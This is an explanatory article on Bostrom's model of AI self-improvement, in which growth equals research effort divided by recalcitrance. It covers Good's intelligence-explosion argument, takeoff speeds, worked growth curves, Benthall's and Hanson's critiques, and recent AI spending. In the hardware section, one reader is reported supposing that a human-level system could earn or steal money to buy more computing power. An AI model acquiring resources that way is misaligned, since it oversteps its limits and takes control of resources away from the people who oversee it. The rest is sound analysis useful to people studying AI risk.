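# Modelling progress toward superintelligence as research effort divided by what slows it down

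## The equation and the ideas behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems become good enough at AI research to design better AI systems, which are better researchers in turn, and so on until they reach superintelligence, a level of intellectual ability vastly greater than that of people. Nobody has observed such a process, so writers on the subject reason about it with simple models of growth. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) proposed a model in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by its resistance to improvement.

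### Good's argument

The idea is about fifty years older than the equation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good's article with the basic argument and notes that people now often call the explosion "the singularity".

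In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the design process has to repeat. A first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including designing a successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

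A loop in which machines design better machines does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, each machine may be only slightly better than its maker, and the gains shrink. Good therefore needed a further premise about difficulty, which he gave in answer to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that he saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone able to build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence at double the cost.

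Good (1962) had reasoned the same way three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined engineers who start with a machine whose inborn intelligence matches a small lizard's, spend many times as much to match a human baby, and then, for a small percentage more, reach a "baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. An editor of the volume was less sure, and added a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

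None of these estimates was based on measurement. Good's dates were also wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The wrong dates don't affect his argument, which is about what happens after such a machine exists. The guess about difficulty matters more, because the conclusion depends on it.

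### Bostrom's equation

In the fourth chapter of his book, Bostrom separated the work that goes into improving a system from the improvement that a given amount of work yields:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power, or more plainly research effort, is the total "quality-weighted design effort" that people or machines apply to making the system more intelligent, with skilled work counting for more. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort, or how much effort one more unit of improvement takes.

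Suppose 100 equally skilled researchers raise a system's score on some scale of ability by 10 points in a year. Recalcitrance is then 10 researcher-years per point. If the project has 200 such researchers the next year and the score again rises by 10 points, recalcitrance has doubled to 20. If it had stayed at 10, the score would have risen by 20 points.

Recalcitrance in this example is the effort divided by the progress, and Bostrom notes that anyone who knew both could calculate it this way. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 guide to the chapter for an online reading group, therefore lists the equation as "true by definition". No observation could refute it, and on its own it predicts nothing. Forecasts require additional claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change, and those claims can be wrong. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies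 how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance.

Recalcitrance can rise or fall as work proceeds. Researchers often make the easiest improvements first, leaving the harder ones for later, but some improvements make further ones easier. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the end is faster again because few pieces and gaps remain.

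### What goes into AI progress

The four main inputs to progress in AI are researchers, computing power, data and algorithms. Researchers think of ideas, write code and run experiments. Computing power, in practice chips and the electricity to run them, is used to train a system, experiment on smaller versions and run the finished product. Data are the text, images and other records from which a system learns. Algorithms are the design of the system and the procedure by which it learns from the data. Bostrom divides what developers can improve in a machine slightly differently, into algorithms, hardware and "content", by which he means everything a system knows or has stored, as opposed to its core design.

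These inputs are hard to assign to only the top or only the bottom of the fraction. When a company buys more chips, its researchers can run more experiments, which increases effort. The same chips can also run the AI system faster or in more copies, which improves the system.

The distinction between better software and more hardware matters more for the speed of progress. Better software means better algorithms or data, which let the same chips accomplish more, while more hardware means running the same software on more or faster chips. In 1962, Good wrote that better computers and better programming techniques were greatly accelerating work on artificial intelligence, "especially the latter".

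In the recent models Ord describes, the labour that AI can supply equals the computing power devoted to it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company with enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher can reach 2,000 copies by doubling its chips, or by finding software that needs half as much computing power per copy. The labour is the same either way, but the waiting time may be very different, because the company can copy new software onto chips it already owns, while a large increase in the world's supply of chips requires new factories. For this reason, Bostrom expected growth through physical construction to take somewhat longer than growth through better algorithms.

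Ord argues that models that track only efficiency describe an explosion of labour, whereas Good was writing about better minds. Two thousand competent researchers are not the same as one researcher who surpasses every human being. Ord treats the labour version as something of a lower bound, since an AI workforce could also spend its time making its successors more intelligent.

### Takeoff and crossover

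Bostrom built the equation to examine how long "takeoff" would last, his word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Takeoff begins when a system reaches the human baseline, the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology available in developed countries. It ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly above the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both baselines at roughly their 2014 level so that they do not rise as people acquire better tools.

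How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from how soon it starts. Someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the step from there to superintelligence to take a week.

In Bostrom's scheme, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People would have almost no chance to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, long enough to respond with existing institutions but too short to build new ones. In a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, governments could try out policies, train experts and negotiate treaties. The boundaries are loose, and one chapter later Bostrom also counts weeks as fast. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, because he expected effort to rise during takeoff and saw ways recalcitrance could fall.

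Much of Bostrom's reasoning depends on where the effort comes from. He adds up three contributions: the AI system's work on itself, the work of the project building it, and useful work by the rest of the world, such as advances in chip manufacturing. The crossover is the point after which the system's own contribution exceeds the other two combined. Before the crossover, people supply most of the effort, so making the system more capable adds only a little to the total. Afterward, any gain in the system's capability brings a roughly proportional gain in the effort that goes into improving it further.

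Many technologies contribute to their own improvement without coming close to crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster. Its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours using it, so the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a negligible gain. For Google to reach crossover, a 10% improvement in its products would have to make its staff nearly 10% more productive. In 2014, Grace found this fairly hard to imagine, though easier for Google than for most projects.

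### Linear, exponential and singular growth

Effort and recalcitrance together determine how intelligence grows over time. Two common patterns are linear and exponential growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Someone who puts $100 under a mattress each month has $1,200 after one year and $12,000 after ten. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. Savings that earn 7% a year double in about ten years and double again in the next ten, however large the sum has become.

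In singular growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. The human population once appeared to be growing in this way. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population. The population was then doubling about every 30 years, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). On the fitted curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025. Each doubling takes roughly half the remaining time, so there is always time for another before the final date, when the formula gives an infinite population. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

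The day passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who says that the formula's projections were relatively accurate from the 1960s through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the formula went wrong because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

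Ord is not sure that anyone who works on singular models of AI believes that capability will actually become infinite. The usual claim is that a singular curve might fit part of the process better than an exponential one, until some limit takes over. Exponential curves have the same weakness, since many turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off. Mathematicians call the date at which the formula breaks down a singularity, which is a narrower meaning than the one Chalmers records. Bostrom proposed dropping the word because of its "techno-utopian connotations", though he uses it in the mathematical sense for one of his example curves.

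His equation can produce all three shapes. Growth is linear if effort and recalcitrance are both constant. The faster curves require effort that rises with the system's ability, recalcitrance that falls, or both.

### What slows progress

A bottleneck is anything that keeps extra effort from producing proportionally faster progress. Some bottlenecks divide the effort. Once researchers have used up the easy ideas, each further gain takes more work, so a laboratory that doubles its staff may move no faster than before. Others cap what effort can achieve. If every experiment needs chips and all the chips are in use, adding researchers doesn't speed up progress. Others impose a delay. In Bostrom's example of genetic selection for intelligence, the children have to grow up first, however much money the programme spends.

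Dividing effort by recalcitrance works well for bottlenecks that reduce the speed of progress by some factor, but less well for delays and caps on speed. When extra effort yields no extra speed, the equation holds only if recalcitrance rises in proportion to effort. Recalcitrance is then no longer a fixed property of the system, but depends on how much effort people apply.

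## How the growth curve depends on effort and difficulty

To turn Bostrom's equation into a growth curve, let I stand for the system's intelligence, R for its recalcitrance, and dI/dt for the rate at which I changes over time. The simplest assumption about effort is that people outside the system supply a fixed amount, b, while the system supplies an amount proportional to its own intelligence, aI. The equation is then

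**dI/dt = (aI + b) / R**

and the crossover comes when aI equals b. Bostrom expects outside effort to grow once a system looks promising, so a fixed b is a simplification.

### Constant recalcitrance

For example, a system could start with intelligence I = 1. Outside researchers supply 9 units of effort a year, the system supplies 1 unit a year for each point of its intelligence, and each further point takes 10 units of effort. Total effort is 10 units a year at first, enough to gain one point a year. As the system improves, it contributes more effort, so later points come faster.

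The curve is easiest to find by working with I + b/a, which is I + 9 here. This quantity grows at a yearly rate equal to a tenth of its current value, so it grows exponentially. The solution is I + 9 = 10e^(t/10), where t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. Intelligence is about 3.2 after two years, 18 after ten and 65 after twenty.

The crossover comes at I = 9, after nearly six years, and the curve has no kink there. The system's percentage growth rate falls the whole time, from 100% a year at the start to 20% at the crossover and then toward 10%, because the outside researchers' fixed contribution is large compared with I early on and negligible later.

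In a box on the mathematics of takeoff, Bostrom considers a simpler case in which the system supplies all the effort (b = 0) and spends all its intelligence on improving itself (a = 1). The solution is I = Ae^(t/R), where A is the starting level, so intelligence doubles in about 0.69R. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be only seconds in some scenarios, but that comes from his view of how fast computers could improve their own software, since the equation allows exponential growth at any speed.

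Exponential growth is therefore not necessarily explosive. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest a year, whose balance takes about 70 years to double. Computing power grew about 60% a year for decades and improved roughly ten billion times in total, but the post argues that even this did not fundamentally change human existence.

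### Falling recalcitrance

Bostrom's other worked case starts before the crossover, when outsiders do nearly all the work. He supposes that their effort is constant but the system's capability still doubles every 18 months. This requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/I, so that a system twice as capable needs half as much effort for each further point of capability.

If recalcitrance keeps falling in this way, the system's own effort soon speeds up its growth considerably. With suitable units, the equation becomes dI/dt = (b + I)I. At the crossover, total effort is twice what it was when outsiders worked alone. The next doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, and the three after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months.

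The times these doublings take add up to a finite total. Under this equation, the system's share of the total effort, I/(b + I), doubles every 18 months. The share is one half at the crossover, so it would reach one 18 months later, which is possible only if I is infinite. Bostrom says the system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. A more precise figure is 17.97 months, about 19 hours before I would become infinite.

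The assumption that constant effort would produce the 18-month doubling is weak. Bostrom notes that spending on chip factories and the number of people in the industry both rose while chips improved, so improvement per unit of effort was slower than the doubling rate implies. He suggests that advances in software might make up the difference. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, doubts that the record shows falling recalcitrance, because growing effort alone may explain the progress.

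### Rising recalcitrance

Now suppose recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = sI for some constant s. Dividing gives

**dI/dt = a/s + b/(sI)**

As I grows, the outside researchers' term, b/(sI), shrinks and the rate of improvement approaches the constant a/s, so the curve approaches a straight line. Each gain makes the system a better researcher by some percentage and makes the next gain harder by the same percentage, so the two effects cancel. Progress therefore doesn't speed up, even when the system does almost all of its own research.

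### The dividing line

A single formula covers all of these cases once the system does nearly all the work. If effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is proportional to some power of I, dividing one by the other leaves

**dI/dt = kI^p**

The constant k sets the speed of growth, and the exponent p sets the shape of the curve. Constant recalcitrance gives p = 1, recalcitrance that falls as 1/I gives p = 2, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to I gives p = 0. Hoffman and Ord both use this form, and economists build the exponent from several effects. The table follows four systems that start at I = 1 with k = 1 per year, so they all initially improve at the same speed.

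| p | Recalcitrance | I after 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rises in proportion to I | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 6 |
| 1/2 | rises as the square root of I | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 12.25 |
| 1 | constant | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 148 |
| 2 | falls as 1/I | 2 | 10 | 100 | none: infinite at 1 year |

For any p other than 1, the solution from this starting point is I = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)). When p is below 1, the bracketed term keeps growing, and I rises as a power of time. For example, p = 1/2 gives I = (1 + kt/2)². When p is above 1, the bracketed term shrinks and reaches zero after 1/((p − 1)k) years, when I becomes infinite.

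Under this formula, an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time only if p is greater than 1, because only then is each doubling shorter than the last by a constant factor. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. With p = 2 that factor is one half, so if the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and the whole series fits into one year. With p = 1 every doubling takes the same time, and with p = 1/2 each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

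Recalcitrance can also rise faster than effort, which makes p negative. If it rises as the square of intelligence, p = −1, and a system takes 49.5 years to grow from I = 1 to I = 10. The same growth takes 9 years with p = 0, 2.3 years with p = 1, and 0.9 years with p = 2.

Growth curves with p close to 1 look almost the same at first but later diverge widely. After one year, I is 2.59 for p = 0.9, 2.72 for p = 1 and 2.87 for p = 1.1. After nine years it is about 600, 8,100 and 10 billion, and at ten years the curve for p = 1.1 reaches infinity. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are too rough and noisy to tell such cases apart.

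Recalcitrance need not follow a power of I. Some other formulas produce growth that is faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date. The Princeton CITP post describes a much slower possibility, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Each doubling of intelligence would then add the same amount to the rate of improvement. Intelligence at time T would grow roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

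The post's evidence comes from computer chess, where programs' scores on the standard Elo rating scale rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. Drawing on a background in the theory of computation, the author finds it very plausible that designing machines has similarly diminishing returns. This is an argument by analogy, and the post does not measure the returns in machine design. The analogy also depends on the choice of scale because, as Ord points out, an Elo rating is a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength.

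### Benthall's model

The case of rising recalcitrance is the core of an attack on Bostrom's argument by Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Benthall, of the School of Information at Berkeley, accepts the equation and the assumption that the system's effort grows with its intelligence. He then lets recalcitrance grow along a straight line too, which gives a model with four positive parameters:

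**dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)**

Here d is the part of recalcitrance that does not depend on intelligence, and c is how much each point of intelligence adds to recalcitrance. As I becomes large, b and d become negligible and the speed approaches a/c, so growth is linear in the long run. Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion. He suggests that c could be positive because later improvements would take longer to find.

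The speed approaches its limit from below only if a/c is greater than b/d, a condition Benthall leaves out. The earlier example had 9 units of outside effort and an initial recalcitrance of 10 units per point. If each point gained raises recalcitrance by half a unit, progress speeds up from one point a year toward two. If each point raises it by two units, progress slows from one point a year toward half a point. The omission does not affect the main result. With the half-unit rise, I is about 79 after 50 years, whereas with constant recalcitrance it would be almost 1,500.

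Benthall also writes, incorrectly, that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. Bostrom says that a fast takeoff could occur even with "moderately increasing" recalcitrance if effort grows fast enough. But his box contains no worked example of rising recalcitrance, and Benthall's model supplies one. The model also shows how much Bostrom's claim depends on the word "moderately". If effort is proportional to intelligence, any steady power-law rise in recalcitrance makes growth slower than exponential, and a rise in full proportion to intelligence stops growth from accelerating.

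Linear growth can still produce a short takeoff if the line is steep. A system that improved linearly from human level to superintelligence in one day would have a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. Ord makes a related point about safety, that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

### The limits of prediction

Benthall's four-parameter model only showed what would happen if recalcitrance rose. To argue that it does rise, he looked at prediction, an ability he considers part of all intelligence. To get better at any task, including improving itself, a system must in part get better at making predictions about that task. If prediction is very hard to improve, he reasons, a system cannot bring about an intelligence explosion on its own.

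He models prediction with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

**P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)**

P(H) is the prior, the probability given to a hypothesis H before seeing the data D. P(D|H) is the probability of seeing those data if H is true, P(D) is their overall probability, and P(H|D) is the probability of H after seeing the data. Suppose 1% of people have an illness, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. A positive result raises a person's probability of illness from 1% to about 9%.

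A system could improve such a prediction by doing the calculation more accurately, doing it faster, starting from a better prior, or collecting better data. Benthall assigns each of these a limit and a recalcitrance:

| Factor | Limit on performance | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a perfect calculation | infinite at the limit |
| Speed | the maximum speed of the hardware | infinite at the limit |
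| Prior | the true prior | infinite, because the system cannot alter it |
| Data | none | unknown |

No system can improve on perfectly accurate calculation, and no program can run faster than its hardware allows. Benthall treats the prior as unalterable by definition, because it is what the system believes independently of data, and the system has no intelligent way to revise those beliefs without data. Better data would help, but the system has to get them from the outside world. He concludes that a system would not get far by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. Regulators of computing hardware and data storage might therefore matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

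### How close the limits are

The existence of a limit is weak evidence about growth far below it. Readers of the forum LessWrong made this objection when Benthall posted *Don't Fear the Reaper* there. One wrote that he had shown self-improvement must stop somewhere, which was already widely accepted, whereas the dispute is about what happens near human level. Another added that his argument required recalcitrance to rise at least in proportion to intelligence in that range, and that he had given little support for this.

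A standard formula for growth under a ceiling, dI/dt = kI(1 − I/K), illustrates the objection. Recalcitrance becomes infinite at the ceiling K, just as in Benthall's table. Suppose the system starts at human level, I = 1, and k is 1 per year. If K is 1,000, the ceiling slows growth by only 1% when the system is at I = 10, and it lengthens the climb to I = 500 from 6.2 years to 6.9. If K is 2, the system never reaches twice its starting intelligence. Benthall's argument applies equally to both cases and gives no way to tell which is real.

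Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human expertise and intelligence to see how far an AI system could surpass it. Sotala found real limits to prediction, but none that seemed to put a meaningful upper bound on what AI could do in practice. He also found no significant minimum for the time needed to achieve superhuman ability. These findings leave a rapid rise possible but don't show that it is likely. Ord lists several ceilings that a system could reach long before any limit of intelligence itself. For example, the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power far from optimally.

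Benthall's treatment of the prior has a separate problem. One of the LessWrong readers pointed out that people and machines acquire good starting assumptions through experience, which is a large part of becoming intelligent. Real reasoners also have too little memory and data to apply Bayes' rule perfectly, so much of their skill lies in finding good approximations. If existing systems approximate it poorly, better algorithms could bring large gains before they reach the limit set by perfect accuracy.

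### Acquiring hardware and data

Two of Benthall's limits also change if the system can obtain resources. Faster hardware raises the limit on speed, and his table lists data as having no limit and an unknown recalcitrance. Hoffman models a system that can divide its effort between improving its software and earning money for more hardware. Its intelligence is I = S^α × H^β, where S is software quality, H is the amount of hardware, and the exponents measure how much each contributes. Growth is exponential if the exponents add up to 1, slower if they add up to less, and singular if they add up to more.

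If both exponents are 1/2, a system must quadruple the quality of its software to double its intelligence on fixed hardware. Assume also that every starting value is 1 and that one unit of effort adds one unit of either input. The intelligence of a system that can only rewrite its software then grows linearly, as I = 1 + t/2, which is what Benthall predicted. A system that can also add hardware does best, according to Hoffman's analysis, by splitting its effort equally between the two, and its intelligence grows exponentially, as I = e^(t/2). After ten years, the first system's intelligence is 6 and the second's is about 148.

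This result holds only if the price of hardware stays fixed. Bostrom thinks this is roughly true in the short term, when twice the money buys twice as many computers. Later, the owners of AI systems could bid up the price of the world's existing computers, and new factories normally take years to build. The price also matters more to a system that already needs a supercomputer than to one that runs on a personal computer.

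Data may be harder to buy than chips. One of the LessWrong readers thought that a new AI system with internet access would have far more to read than it could process in any reasonable time. Developers have since trained language models on much of the public web, so a future system would have less new text to learn from. Ord adds that existing data contain little about many subjects, especially those that depend on knowledge people can't easily put into words. If a system had to obtain such knowledge through slow experiments, recalcitrance could rise as Benthall describes. Benthall acknowledges that his is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

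The dispute is therefore about how R changes with I, and Bostrom's equation is compatible with any answer. Bostrom wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve around human level was not yet well characterised. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless researchers assume a particular formula, because progress could speed up or slow down at higher levels and reverse the result. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it.

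## Bostrom's case that effort will rise and difficulty will fall

Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance near human level, but he gave reasons for expecting it to be low there. He also expected effort to grow, first because people would invest more in a promising system and later because the system would work on itself. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace reconstructed the argument in ten steps, which run roughly as follows:

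1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by recalcitrance.
2. AI research will probably become easier, or at least no harder, when AI reaches human level.
3. People will put more effort into AI after that.
4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay high for some time before crossover.
5. A high ratio before crossover will cause explosive growth, or else crossover is already close.
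6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort will rise faster and faster as the system becomes more capable.
8. Recalcitrance will not rise much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So a system at crossover will become superintelligent within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

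Grace cites pages of the book for steps 2, 3 and 7, but not for steps 4, 5 and 8, which are assumptions the argument seems to need. She did not think the argument held and considered step 5 the most controversial.

### Improving people and organisations

Bostrom first considered ways of raising intelligence without advanced AI, and he judged that progress on most of them would be difficult. Better nutrition helps people who are severely malnourished, but the worst deficiencies have mostly disappeared outside the poorest countries, and extra food does not make well-fed people more intelligent. He thought education probably has diminishing returns too. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for some 60 years, but the rise appears to have stopped or reversed in Britain, Denmark and Norway. Bostrom did not take this as proof of diminishing returns, because nobody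 knows what caused the rise, and some unrelated harm could be hiding further gains.

Improving intelligence with drugs or genetic selection might get easier before it gets harder. Few researchers have looked for drugs that improve a healthy mind, so some easy gains may remain. Cheap genetic tests and embryo selection would let parents draw on existing genetic variation without the many generations that selective breeding takes. Once they had used the best variants, further gains would again be difficult. A fast or moderate takeoff through genetic selection is unlikely because the children would need time to grow up.

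Progress on brain implants is very difficult at first. If surgeons could easily connect a computer to the cortex and make the two work closely together, recalcitrance might fall sharply. But most of the combined system's intelligence would eventually be in the computer, so improving the system would be about as hard as improving an AI.

People already put enormous effort into improving organisations, and Bostrom estimated that this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Part of that effort only keeps organisations from getting worse as circumstances change. Even radical reform would hardly produce more than a slow takeoff, because people in organisations work at human speed. Bostrom rated the internet's recalcitrance as moderate and expected it to rise once developers had used up easy ideas such as email and search engines.

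### Emulated brains

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Creating the first one would require new techniques for scanning brains and interpreting the images, and possibly hundreds of scanning machines. Improving it afterward would mostly be a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to one region of the cortex and see what happened, simplify the code, or scan a more talented person. Managers could also reorganise work around emulated employees, whom they could copy, reset and run at different speeds.

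Bostrom therefore expected recalcitrance to fall sharply once the first human emulation worked, then rise again as the easy improvements ran out. Laws that restricted copying emulations or set a minimum wage for them could raise it sooner, but competition between employers or countries could eliminate those restrictions.

For step 2, this example suggests that the difficulty of reaching human level may be a poor predictor of the difficulty of going further, because the two tasks can be of different kinds. Bostrom called it "a very unsafe assumption" that going further must be harder just because it starts from a higher level.

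### A missing insight

Bostrom thought the recalcitrance of AI algorithms was hard to predict, but he described three ways it might be low.

First, researchers might have everything they need except one key idea. Once someone found it, a system could jump from below human level to far above it. Grace found this conceivable but said it seems to happen rarely on a large scale. The same could also be true of any project, not just one involving intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that innovation consists mostly of many small advances and a few larger ones. He added that academic progress is not lumpy in any field when measured by citations per paper. This evidence is indirect, since a paper's citations don't show how much it would improve a machine.

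Second, an AI might contain a specialised part and a general reasoning part, and use whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised part always scores 50, while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year. The system scores 50 for four years and then starts to gain 10 points a year. Its recalcitrance appears infinite and then drops sharply, although the general part was equally easy to improve throughout.

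Third, people may judge machines on too human a scale. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a "village idiot" and Einstein seem far apart to us but are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could therefore seem stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in about a month.

Grace objected that the second and third cases explain how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason for it to be low. These cases do give forecasters a reason not to extrapolate from a long period of apparently slow progress. But the missing insight is then the only argument that better algorithms would be easy to find, and it has little historical support.

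### Unread text

Even if algorithms are hard to improve, a system could become more intelligent by learning more. Bostrom's example starts with TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person would. He imagines a much later successor that reads as fast as TextRunner but with the comprehension of a ten-year-old. This system thinks faster than an adult and has a better memory but knows much less, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within a few weeks it reads everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent.

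Bostrom calls a reserve of this kind an overhang. Grace asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet while still learning to read well. Such reserves look huge only if one imagines an AI that reaches human level without having used any. She expected developers to use every source of improvement they could find on the way.

Other members of the reading group suggested ways around this. One suggested that systems below human level might not really be able to read at all, so the ability arrives suddenly, but conceded that this suddenness would also need explaining. Another thought that a machine with superhuman speed and memory would become superintelligent as soon as the quality of its thinking reached human level.

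Events have favoured Grace's view on unread text. Developers trained models on web text without waiting for a machine that could understand it as well as a child. Much of the text came from Common Crawl, a free collection of billions of web pages. According to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, Common Crawl supplied about 80% of the tokens, or word fragments, in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. More than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on it.

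Some of the reserve remains, however. The research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Silicon Canals reports Epoch's forecast that leading developers could use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if recent trends continue. Private text would still remain, but a new system no longer starts with the whole reserve unused.

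### Hardware for sale

Bostrom's third reserve was computing power. A project whose software reached human level could buy or rent more computers to run more copies of it, or to run it faster. If the system worked on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware. Chips designed for the system might multiply its computing power by another 10 to 100. Beyond that, the project would have to wait for new factories and better chips.

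Grace's objection applies here too. If hardware is cheap and useful, developers should be using a lot of it before their systems reach human level. One reader replied that a human-level system could earn or steal money to buy more, but thought this would matter mainly to a tiny team, since a large government project would already have plenty.

By 2026 the leading developers had far greater resources than the owner of a single personal computer. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were expected to make more than $720 billion in capital investments that year, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. A thousandfold increase in that spending would cost several times the world's annual economic output.

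A smaller reserve remains in chips that other companies own, which a leading AI laboratory could buy or rent. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is probably outside the leading laboratories. But a laboratory that controlled a tenth of the world's AI chips could expand at most tenfold before it had to wait for manufacturers. Bostrom allowed for such a case when he wrote that the first human-level system might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, at a time when chips were no longer improving at their old rate. For such reasons, he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

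Grace also stressed that a reserve can speed up progress only once. A jump that multiplied a system's intelligence by 100 might take it much of the way to superintelligence, but later doublings would keep getting faster only if recalcitrance kept falling.

### More investment

Even if recalcitrance stays level, progress speeds up when effort grows. Bostrom expected effort to grow in two phases. In the first, before crossover, the system's promise attracts more researchers and more money for computers. He thought the increase could be especially dramatic if human-level AI came as a surprise and a small project suddenly became the focus of research around the world, though some of the new money would go to competing projects.

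Investors increased their spending on AI without waiting for it to reach human level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

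This early surge leaves less room for a sudden one later, although spending can still rise. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that it would exceed $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the computing power sold each quarter would take about five years to grow a hundredfold, which fits a moderate takeoff better than a fast one.

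How much extra funding speeds up progress is a separate question. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government funding in developed countries rose steeply in the early 1980s because of US energy policy after the 1979 oil crisis. She found "surprisingly little relationship" between funding and several measures of progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. Grace chose this example before she knew the result, which makes the finding more credible, but it is only one case and she did not look beyond the graphs. In Bostrom's equation, either recalcitrance must have risen along with effort, or the extra money took many years to have an effect.

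### One project against the world

Bostrom's second phase begins at crossover, so he needs a reason to think a system will get that far. Hanson doubted that a single project would. He accepted that machines would eventually do almost all mental work better than people, and that economic growth might speed up greatly as a result. But he found it implausible that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from weaker than one person to stronger than everyone else combined.

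Hanson's main reason was that the rest of the world is also using software to improve software. If better tools help everyone about equally, they don't give the project a lead. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then lose the income from selling them. Hanson also thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills. On that view, a project would have to improve thousands of components, with no central one whose improvement would make all the others better.

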